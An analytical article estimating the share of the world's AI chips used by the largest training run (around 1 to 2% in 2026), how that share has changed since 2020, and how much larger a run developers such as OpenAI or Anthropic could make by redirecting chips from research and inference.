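# Share of the world's AI compute used by the largest training run, and how fast it could rise

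## What it means for one training run to use a share of the world's AI compute

Companies build AI models such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude in training runs, which are long calculations spread over many thousands of specialised chips. A training run's compute share is the fraction of the world's AI computing capacity that it uses while it lasts. For the largest runs, this is roughly one or two percent. The remaining capacity goes to answering users' questions, choosing advertisements and videos, running experiments and training other models.

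The share matters for how smooth AI progress is likely to be, because developers can move chips between jobs much faster than factories can make new ones. Many people expect AI to improve steadily because its inputs grow fairly steadily. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, reports that capital spending at the largest cloud companies grows by a relatively steady 70% a year. But a developer could, in principle, start a run five times as large as its last one by taking chips off other work, without any increase in the world's total chips. How much better the resulting model would be is a separate question, since ability does not rise in proportion to compute.

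### What a training run consists of

Compute is calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip. The relevant chips are what Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* calls AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

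A model's size and the amount of its training data are enough to estimate the FLOP used to train it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives the usual derivation. A model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it processes text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, the forward pass through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula includes only those. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

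Most of those operations usually occur in pretraining, when the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then adapts the model to tasks. In one form, reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each token takes more operations than in pretraining because the model must write the attempts before learning from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, or ten if the method also runs a fixed reference copy of the model.

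The final training run, which produces a released model, consists of pretraining and post-training. The experiments that come before it include trials at various scales, the generation of synthetic data (text that a model writes for later training), and whole models that a company never releases (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Inference comes after the final run and means running the trained model, either for customers or inside the company.

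What counts as part of the final run is partly a convention. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the EU's AI Act exclude exploratory research that only yields lessons for the researchers, but include the generation of non-public synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Denain and Wu count synthetic data as research instead. Estimates of the same run's compute can therefore differ even if nobody has made an error. The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%.

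### From chips to FLOP

AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, a TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The conversion uses the makers' specifications, and real performance can differ.

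No chip runs at its specified peak for long, because chips have to wait for data from memory or other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that a workload achieves. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the typical range for training language models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming above 40%.

The FLOP that a set of chips delivers follows from four numbers:

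**FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds**

An H100e with a peak of 9.9e14 FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), performs about 3.4e21 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 5e26 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, would need about 146,000 H100e for 100 days.

The 40% utilisation figure may be too high. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pretraining in steady running, and 18% with the slow periods after restarts included. *EngGPT2* (2026) also reports 21% for the main part of pretraining, falling to 14% and 8% in later stages on other data. *Apertus* (2025), on a Swiss open model, gives enough detail to calculate utilisation. Training used 6.74e24 FLOP and would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 chips with roughly the H100's peak speed, which also implies 21%. The main run's 6 million chip-hours, which exclude failures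 and downtime, imply about 32%. None of these teams is a frontier developer, and the leading companies may well do better. At 21%, though, one H100e yields only 1.8e21 FLOP in 100 days, so the 5e26 FLOP run would need about 278,000 of them.

Reinforcement learning gets lower utilisation than pretraining because a model generates text one token at a time, and chips spend much of that time waiting on memory. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The difference between these two ranges reflects how little anyone outside the companies knows about the real figure. A run with a lot of reinforcement learning can therefore occupy many more chips than its FLOP would suggest.

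### Which number format the H100e uses

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the operations per second, with some loss of precision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines the H100e by 8-bit operations, of which an H100 can perform 1.979e15 per second. That is twice the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.9e14, which the worked case uses. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses their 16-bit speed instead.

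Using the 16-bit or the 8-bit peak rarely changes the count of the stock in H100e, since most chips run twice as fast in 8-bit and their ratios to the H100 stay the same. The choice matters a good deal when converting the stock into FLOP, because the peak has to match the format in which the developer trains, and the utilisation has to refer to that same peak. A run at 40% of the 16-bit peak is at only 20% of the 8-bit peak. If a run trains in 16-bit and an analyst multiplies the world's H100e by the 8-bit peak while keeping the 40%, the world's capacity comes out at double its true size and the run's share at half. If the run trains in 8-bit and the analyst uses the 16-bit peak, the share comes out at up to double its true size.

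It is unclear which number format the largest runs use. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that a 16-bit format was the default, while 8-bit training was only emerging and would perhaps become standard by around 2028. But that analysis could identify the format for only 272 of 837 models, and many prominent recent models were among those it could not identify. In its more recent explanation of the H100e, Epoch says it chose 8-bit because major AI labs now widely train in it. Any estimate that starts from a run's FLOP is therefore uncertain by a factor of up to two. Denain and Wu allow for a smaller gain from 8-bit training, about 1.5 times, for the one model in their sample that used it.

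### Chips occupied and FLOP used

People use "share of the world's compute" to mean either the share of chips a run occupies at one moment or the share of FLOP it uses over a period.

Suppose the world has 10 million H100e. One company trains a model on 1 million of them for 10 days, and another trains a model on 100,000 for 100 days. Both runs use 10 million H100e-days, so at equal utilisation they perform the same number of FLOP. The short run uses 10% of the world's chips while it lasts, and the long run uses 1%. Over the whole 100 days, each run uses 1% of the billion H100e-days available.

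The two measures agree if the period is the run's own duration and the number of chips stays constant. They differ when the period is longer than the run, or when the run changes size, for instance when pretraining fills a cluster for a month and post-training then uses a small part of it for three. A share of FLOP is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the period. The size of a cluster is a poor substitute for either measure. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but according to Epoch, the largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000.

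Compute share, properly speaking, is the measure in FLOP:

**Compute share = FLOP of the largest run ÷ FLOP the global stock could have performed over the same period at the same utilisation**

The global stock here means chips installed and running, since chips in storage cannot train anything. This stock grows during a run, so its average over that period is the sensible denominator. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts the latest growth of 8-bit capacity at 2.6 times a year, or about 30% in 100 days. At that rate, a 100-day run that starts on 1.2% of the world's chips and keeps the same number ends on about 0.9%.

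The same utilisation appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and the compute share equals the run's share of the world's chip-time. Outsiders seldom know the run's chip-time, so they estimate its FLOP from parameters and tokens, and then have to assume a utilisation to compare it with the world's stock of AI chips. If they assume 40% and the run achieved 20%, they understate its share by half.

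The companion quantity is the reallocation multiple, which gives the size of the run that somebody could do with chips that already exist:

**Reallocation multiple = (assigned chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds) ÷ FLOP of the current largest run**

A million H100e running for 100 days at 40% utilisation yields 3.4e27 FLOP, nearly seven times a run of 5e26. If duration and utilisation stay the same, the actor's share of the world's chips divided by the current run's share of compute gives how many times larger the actor's run could be. An actor with 10% of the stock could do a run ten times as large as one that uses 1%, and the entire stock could do one a hundred times as large. Running the same chips for longer also raises the multiple, so a fair comparison holds the number of days fixed. Erben and colleagues put the usual length of leading runs at two to four months.

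### The share as a product of fractions

The chips in a final training run sit inside a developer's research budget, which sits inside the developer's total compute, which sits inside the world's. The share is therefore a product:

**Compute share = developer's part of world compute × research's part of the developer's compute × final run's part of research**

The best public figures are for OpenAI. Epoch estimates that it used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, most of it rented, and that about half of its compute spending in 2025 went to research and development. Denain and Wu put final training runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. (For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they find 22.6% and 12.3%.) Multiplying the OpenAI figures gives about 0.5% to 0.7% of the world's AI compute for all its final training runs together,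 but this is only a rough illustration because the figures come from different years.

The share also depends heavily on the period measured. The 9.6% is spread over a whole year. If all of it went to one four-month run, that run would use about 30% of research compute during those months. This is an upper bound, because OpenAI released several models.

| Fraction | Over a whole year | During a four-month run, at most | Where more compute would come from |
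|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's part of world compute | 12.5% | 12.5% | Other companies' chips |
| Research's part of the developer's compute | 50% | 50% | Inference |
| Final run's part of research | 10% | 30% | Experiments and smaller runs |
| Product | 0.6% | 1.9% | |

A run could get more compute by raising any of the fractions, and the gains multiply. Within the four months, giving the run all of the research compute would make it a little over three times as large. Adding the inference chips would double that, to between six and seven times its original size. The remaining factor of eight would have to come from outside the developer's own fleet.

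A developer can free chips for a training run by suspending its experiments, which takes only an internal decision but means giving up that research. It can also take chips from inference, but then it has to turn customers away. To raise its total share of the world's compute quickly, it has to get chips from others through a contract, a merger or a government order.

Denain and Wu caution that their percentages measure spending, not FLOP, since experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, with failed jobs, debugging and idle time in between. This hardly affects the compute share, because spending roughly follows chip-time, but it does affect the size of a jump. Chips moved from experiments to a well-tuned final run would perform more FLOP than before, so a run that absorbed them would raise the world's total training FLOP as well as its own.

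## How large the share is now and how it has changed

The largest training run of 2026 with a public estimate produced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It probably used between 1% and 2% of the world's running AI chips while it lasted. The share could have been anywhere from about 0.5% to 3%, because outsiders can only estimate how many chips were running and how efficiently OpenAI used its own. The share seems to have been near this level since about 2022, and was probably much lower in 2020.

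### How many chips there are

Epoch AI publishes the most complete public estimate of the world's AI chips, which nobody counts directly. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch uses earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage to estimate how many chips of each model Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or delivered, then adds them up in H100e. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the total, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), and Google's and Amazon's make up most of the rest.

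By the end of 2025, the total sold was about 20 million H100e. This leaves out chips from smaller designers. It also counts every chip ever sold, so it presumably includes some that have since failed or gone out of use. The overcount should be small, because the total tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old.

A bigger uncertainty is how many of the sold chips were running. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install hardware after delivery, and by late 2025 it said installation took weeks. That suggests a lag of at most a quarter after delivery. The lag after sale could be longer because, as Epoch AI points out, Nvidia and other sellers may record a sale when they ship to a server manufacturer, before any cloud company has the chips. If the lag after sale was one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold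 by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. A two-quarter lag lowers the figure to about 12 million, the total sold by the end of June.

For 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. Applying this to the 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025 gives about 31 million sold by mid-2026. About 25 million would have been running by then if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, and about 20 million if they take two quarters. These three numbers are extrapolations from Epoch's figures, so they are less certain than those for 2025.

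The same method gives estimates for earlier years. If the total tripled in 2025, about 6.7 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2024, and about 13.3 million were added in 2025. Epoch also estimates that the capacity added in 2025 was 2.7 times the capacity added in 2024. That means about 4.9 million were added in 2024, and roughly 1.7 million had been sold by the end of 2023. The 2023 figure could easily be off by 30%, because it is a small difference between two large rounded numbers.

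Published growth rates for the stock range from 2.5 to 3.3 times a year, mostly because they cover different years. The 3.3 figure covers the period since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that it comes from a trend fitted to compute sold each quarter. That period includes 2023, when, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, quarterly sales were growing about sixfold a year. Since 2024, they have grown about 2.5 times a year. Once sales have grown steadily for a while, the stock grows at nearly the same rate, so this fits well with the 2.6 figure for total capacity.

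Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth may be slowing further, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Meanwhile, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped a record 800,000 or so in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. This was double the previous quarter's total and a tenth of all the AI computing power the world had bought by the end of 2025.

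### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The last column of this table shows each median as a share of the 16 million H100e that were running, assuming a one-quarter lag.

| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% interval | Part of the running stock |
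|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 | | 38% |

If only 12 million H100e were running, the five developers used about half of them.

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch uses the power needs of Nvidia's chips and an assumed mix of chip generations to convert these figures to 103,000 H100e in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.74 million in 2025. Dividing OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending in 2025 by plausible rental prices gives a broadly similar estimate. OpenAI therefore used about 6% of all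 the chips sold by the end of 2023, about 6% by the end of 2024 and about 9% by the end of 2025.

The figure for Anthropic is less certain. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about 70% of OpenAI's, and Epoch's median estimates give almost the same ratio. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch says this may be because Anthropic's spending rose towards the end of the year. If Anthropic's compute were also 40% of OpenAI's, it would have had about 700,000 H100e, which is below the 90% interval. That looks too low, because Anthropic had around 500,000 H100e at a single Amazon site in Indiana and rented many more chips elsewhere.

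The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies own many more chips than the labs use. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own Gemini models. The rest is split between DeepMind and products such as recommender systems, which choose what users see next. Outside analysts estimate that Meta's compute was split about evenly between recommenders and frontier AI in mid-2025, though the company then shifted towards frontier AI.

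The other 60% or so of the running stock has many users and uses. Epoch does not attempt a full breakdown, but suggests that they include smaller developers of language models, companies running models that anyone can download, recommender systems, and models for images, sound, biology and robotics. Some of this stock runs OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the customers of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch leaves that portion out of the two developers' own totals because they do not control the chips. Including it would add at most about 5% of the world's stock to those totals.

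The leading developers' share has probably grown since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI. According to Parekh's newsletter on Anthropic's data centres (2026, in *AI*), the company's capacity rises from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026. That is a 3.6-fold increase in electrical power, and the increase in compute is larger because newer chips perform better per watt. The world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold over the same period. Some of Anthropic's increase came from another developer, since it has rented xAI's first large data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e.

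### How much compute the largest runs used

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. In October, the *New York Times* published figures for OpenAI's models, which Parekh relays in another newsletter: training took 18 quintillion calculations (1.8e19) for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (1e27) for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-6 Astra figure is round and could plausibly be off by a factor of two, depending on how much post-training it includes, but that run is still the best available candidate for the largest.

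Estimates for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, have varied a great deal. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in ability with Mythos Preview, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos used around 1e27 FLOP, which he based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. A comment on the post *My picture of the present in AI* shows how to make such an estimate. Each leading company had 1 to 2 gigawatts in late 2025. If 300 megawatts of that went to one run, it would power about 200,000 H100s, which together can perform 4e20 8-bit operations per second. Three months at 40% utilisation then gives 1.3e27 FLOP.

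Both estimates start from the chips a company had and a guess at what part of them went to one run. That guess is effectively the compute share, so the estimates are not much use for measuring it.

Anthropic has since given some evidence of its own. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In a statement released with the article, fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate the compute used to train Claude, as the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 1e26 FLOP each, and many used far less.

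At 40% utilisation, a training run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100 equivalents for 100 days, which is only about 2.5% of the compute Anthropic had in December 2025. According to 机器之心, Kaplan said a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 1e26 FLOP, because better algorithms now account for most of the growth in ability. Kaplan still described compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

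The statement covers only "most" models, so a few could be much larger. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) started a discussion of it the next day on the forum LessWrong and noted that the total includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov, who writes there about AI hardware, replied that the wording is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 1e26. Nesov supposes that the first Fable model used 3e26. The models below 1e26 would then be versions of Opus, Anthropic's next tier down.

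Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* lists distillation (training one model on another's outputs), along with synthetic data, among the methods often left out of a run's compute total. Nesov guesses that one version of Opus may have been distilled from Mythos. If so, that version's own training run could be small only because Anthropic had already done a larger one.

Nesov lowered several guesses after the statement. The earlier guess for the Opus 4 models was 3e26 FLOP in 8-bit, using the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. The new guess is about a quarter of the FLOP but half the chips, because Nesov now supposes that Anthropic trained in the slower 16-bit format. The estimated share of the world's compute therefore fell by only half.

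### The share in 2026

As a first estimate, a training run of 1e27 FLOP is 1.8% of what the 16 million H100 equivalents (H100e) running at the end of 2025 could perform in 100 days. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, each H100e performs 3.4e21 FLOP in that time, so together they could perform 5.5e28 FLOP.

But this compares a run from 2026 with the stock of 2025. The 25 million H100e running in mid-2026 could perform 8.6e28 FLOP in 100 days, which lowers the share to 1.2%. If OpenAI did most of the training early in the year, when about 20 million H100e were running, the share was 1.5%.

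The following cases keep the run at 1e27 FLOP and 100 days and vary what is uncertain about the stock and the chips' performance.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips running, million H100e | 31 | 25 | 20 |
| Number format and utilisation | 8-bit, 40% | 16-bit, 40% | 16-bit, 20% |
| FLOP per H100e in 100 days | 6.8e21 | 3.4e21 | 1.7e21 |
| World capacity, FLOP | 2.1e29 | 8.6e28 | 3.4e28 |
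| Compute share | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

Both ends of the range are unlikely. The low end assumes that every chip sold by mid-2026 was already running. The high end assumes that OpenAI got no better utilisation than the small teams that have published theirs, and that chips took half a year to install.

The central share also depends on how long the run took. It would be about 2% if OpenAI finished the run in 60 days and about 1% if it took 120 days. If the *Times* figure is wrong and no run has exceeded Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, the central share is 0.6%. There could also be a larger run that no outsider has estimated, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have stronger unreleased models.

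The central estimate is consistent with the compute OpenAI had. It implies that the run used about 290,000 H100e for 100 days. That is a sixth of the company's compute at the end of 2025 and a smaller share of what it had by mid-2026.

Most frontier models use a much smaller share. A Claude model trained with 1e26 FLOP in mid-2026 would have used about 0.12% of the world's capacity, a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's share. The figure of one or two percent therefore describes the very largest runs and is a poor guide to what a competitive model needs.

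### The share since 2020

Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. If the world's stock of AI compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the largest run's share of it would seem to have risen by about half each year.

Longer training runs account for most of that rise. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that frontier models' training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. A longer run performs more FLOP without occupying more chips, so the share depends on FLOP per day, which has grown by 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6 times a year. This is only about 8% a year faster than the stock has grown, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in either rate.

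Individual models give a similar picture. This table uses a one-quarter installation lag, 100-day runs and 40% utilisation in 16-bit throughout.

| Model | Approximate training period | FLOP | Chips running, million H100e | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mid-2022 | 2e25 | 0.2–0.4 | 1.5–3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Early 2024 | 4e25 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Grok 4 | First half of 2025 | 5e26 | 8 | 1.8% |
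| GPT-6 Astra | First half of 2026 | 1e27 | 20–25 | 1.2–1.5% |

The GPT-4 row is the least certain. OpenAI never disclosed the model's compute, and 2e25 FLOP is a common outside estimate. The stock for 2022 comes from extending the 3.3-fold trend back from the end of 2023, with some allowance for older chips. Llama 3.1 405B has a well-documented FLOP count, but other companies may have done somewhat larger runs around the same time, so its 0.6% is best read as a minimum for the largest run's share in early 2024. The main uncertainty for Grok 4 is how long training took. If xAI spread it over 200 days, the share was closer to 0.9%.

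The errors in the table are too large to tell whether the share rose or fell between 2022 and 2026. The share appears to have stayed within a factor of two or three of 1% while the world's stock of AI compute grew perhaps 80-fold.

In 2020 the share was probably much smaller. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15e23 FLOP by the usual formula. About 730 of Nvidia's V100 chips could do that in 100 days at 40% utilisation. That would be 1% of the world's compute if the world had only 73,000 such chips. There is no good count for 2020, but Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $3 billion in the year to January 2020, enough for 300,000 V100s at roughly $10,000 each. Some of that revenue came from other products, but the world's stock also included earlier chips and Google's TPUs. The share was probably a few tenths of a percent at most.

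The training compute of OpenAI's models grew much faster at first than it did later. GPT-1 took 1.8e19 operations, which a single H100 could perform in about 13 hours. GPT-3, two years later, used about 17,500 times as much compute. Over the next six years, up to GPT-6 Astra, training compute grew by another factor of about 3,000. The early growth was so fast partly because GPT-1 had used a tiny fraction of the chips that already existed. Once the largest runs were using about 1% of existing chips, further growth depended much more on new ones.

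More recently, the largest known runs have grown more slowly than the world's AI computing capacity. GPT-6 Astra used about twice the compute of Grok 4, roughly a year later, while capacity grew 2.6 times. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5e27 FLOP by mid-2026. Some of this slowdown may only reflect secrecy, since Epoch has had little data on the leading companies' models since early 2025. But if the largest run is still 1e27 FLOP at the end of 2026, when about 39 million H100e should be running, it would use about 0.75% of the world's capacity.

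The next increase may not raise the share much either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced at the end of November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov expects that run to start in January 2027 and guesses that it will use about 1.5e27 FLOP in 16-bit, down from the earlier guess of 6e27 in 8-bit. If chip sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, about 45 million H100e will be running by then. The new guess is about 1% of the world's compute over 100 days, and the old one is about 2%.

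## How much one developer could redirect on its own

With the chips it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could do a training run about six times as large as GPT-6 Astra's, but only if it shut down ChatGPT and all its other research for 100 days. If it suspended only the other research, the run could be about three times as large as Astra's. Diverting chips from serving customers usually loses a developer more revenue than diverting them from research. At Anthropic, the chips that serve customers seem to earn about five times what they cost.

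### Where a developer's compute goes

The most detailed public breakdown of compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and about $2 billion on inference. The estimate draws on documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. They list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch assumes two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. It adds this to training because outsiders do not know how OpenAI distinguishes the two.

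The documents' figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections, but Epoch finds the totals plausible. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion that year, so spending $1.8 billion on inference implies a margin of about 50%. The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Epoch also estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. For most of them, it estimated the training FLOP and converted this to a rental cost. For GPT-4.5, it had better evidence about the cluster, so it calculated the cost from 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. All the final runs together cost roughly $480 million, a little under 10% of research spending, and GPT-4.5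 accounted for most of that.

GPT-4.5 may have taken a larger share of OpenAI's fleet than GPT-6 Astra did. Its cluster had about 63,000 H100s by the middle estimate, and OpenAI probably had around 200,000 H100e in mid-2024, so the run would have used almost a third of the fleet. Dividing the run's cost by OpenAI's compute spending over the same four months gives about a sixth. The twofold difference between the methods suggests how rough all these figures are.

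Research's share of OpenAI's compute fell from about 70% in 2024 to roughly half in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Spending on research compute still grew, from about $5 billion to about $8 billion, because total compute spending more than doubled.

Denain and Wu tested whether OpenAI was unusual in spending so little of its research budget on final runs. They used the listing documents of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu estimated the compute used for the models each company released, allowing for a three-month delay, and priced it at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

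A company behind the frontier can copy what has worked for others, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its research budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, with a share of 22.6%, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind them.

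All three percentages also measure spending, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP. The comparison covers only three companies, and OpenAI spent over 20 times as much as either of the others. It supports little more than the claim that final runs take a minority of research spending.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Anthropic therefore seems to have a larger share of its compute available for a big training run, without taking any from customers, than OpenAI had in 2025.

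According to Anthropic's own figures for one week in July, relayed in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), about 6% of the company's research compute went to safety work and about 12% to research that AI systems drove. Moving the chips from safety work to a training run would therefore add little to the run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as a measure the public could track. If developers published such figures every month, outsiders would have a chance of noticing a large diversion while it was happening.

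### How large the run could be

OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e could perform about 6e27 FLOP in 100 days, while GPT-6 Astra's training run used roughly 1e27 FLOP on about 290,000 H100e. If half of the fleet was used for research, the other 580,000 H100e in that half were running experiments and smaller training runs, and the remaining 870,000 in the fleet were doing inference.

OpenAI has more chips now, and Epoch AI reports that it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If the fleet grows in line with spending, OpenAI will have about 5 million H100e at the end of 2026, and more if computing power gets cheaper. The table gives the size of a 100-day run as a multiple of 1e27 FLOP, assuming the even split between research and inference still holds.

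| Chips assigned to the run | Fleet of 1.74 million H100e | Fleet of 5 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's 290,000 H100e | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus half of the other research chips | 2 | 5 |
| The same, plus half of the inference chips | 2.5 | 5 |
| All research chips | 3 | 9 |
| All research chips and half of the inference chips | 4.5 | 13 |
| The whole fleet | 6 | 17 |

Much of the increase in the last column comes from new chips. If OpenAI gave its next run a sixth of 5 million H100e, the run would reach about 2.9e27 FLOP without any change in the company's priorities. Redirecting the other five-sixths would multiply the run's compute by six, just as it would have a year earlier.

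Because OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is known only roughly, the whole-fleet multiple for that date is between about 4 and 7.5. The table also assumes that one run can use any number of chips at the usual utilisation, which is doubtful for the lower rows.

Other developers could do somewhat less with the fleets they had at the end of 2025. A training run on the whole fleet could use about 5 times the same 1e27 FLOP at Google DeepMind, 4 times at Anthropic, 3 times at Meta and 2 times at SpaceXAI. Anthropic could reach 2.7 times with research chips alone if they make up two-thirds of its fleet. Most of Anthropic's own 2026 models used less than 1e26 FLOP each, so a run on its whole fleet could be more than 40 times as large.

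### What pausing experiments would cost

A developer uses experiments to work out how to do its big run. Researchers test data, model designs and training settings at small scale, then rehearse the final run in what Epoch AI calls derisking runs. A run on all of OpenAI's research chips at the end of 2025 would have used about $4 billion of chip-time at $2 per H100-hour. If a company skipped the rehearsals for a run three times larger than any previous one, it could easily waste much of that money.

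However, a developer has to finish most of those experiments before the run starts, and those that continue during the run are mostly for later models. A developer could therefore complete the preparatory experiments as usual, then suspend nearly everything else when the run begins. It would still need some chips to generate training data and test the model, but the main loss would be about 100 days of research.

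The value of those 100 days depends on how fast research improves training methods. If a year of research lets a company train an equally capable model with a third of the compute, 100 days of research reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.35, while the extra chips make the run three times as large. If a year of research cut the compute needed to a tenth, 100 days would reduce it by a factor of 1.9. The two gains would be equal only if a year of research reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 55.

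This calculation is too favourable to the big run, because only one model gets the extra compute while every later model has 100 days less research behind it. Researchers would also have little to do in the meantime, and the best of them might leave for a rival that still had chips to test their ideas. Kaplan's view that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in ability suggests that the loss of research would be substantial.

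The larger model may also be harder to sell. If a developer uses the extra compute to train a model with more parameters, every answer takes more computation, so the company can serve fewer customers once its inference chips return to serving them. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a financial profile of the company, lists prices that offer some evidence of this. Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much per token as Opus 5.5, which is from the tier below.

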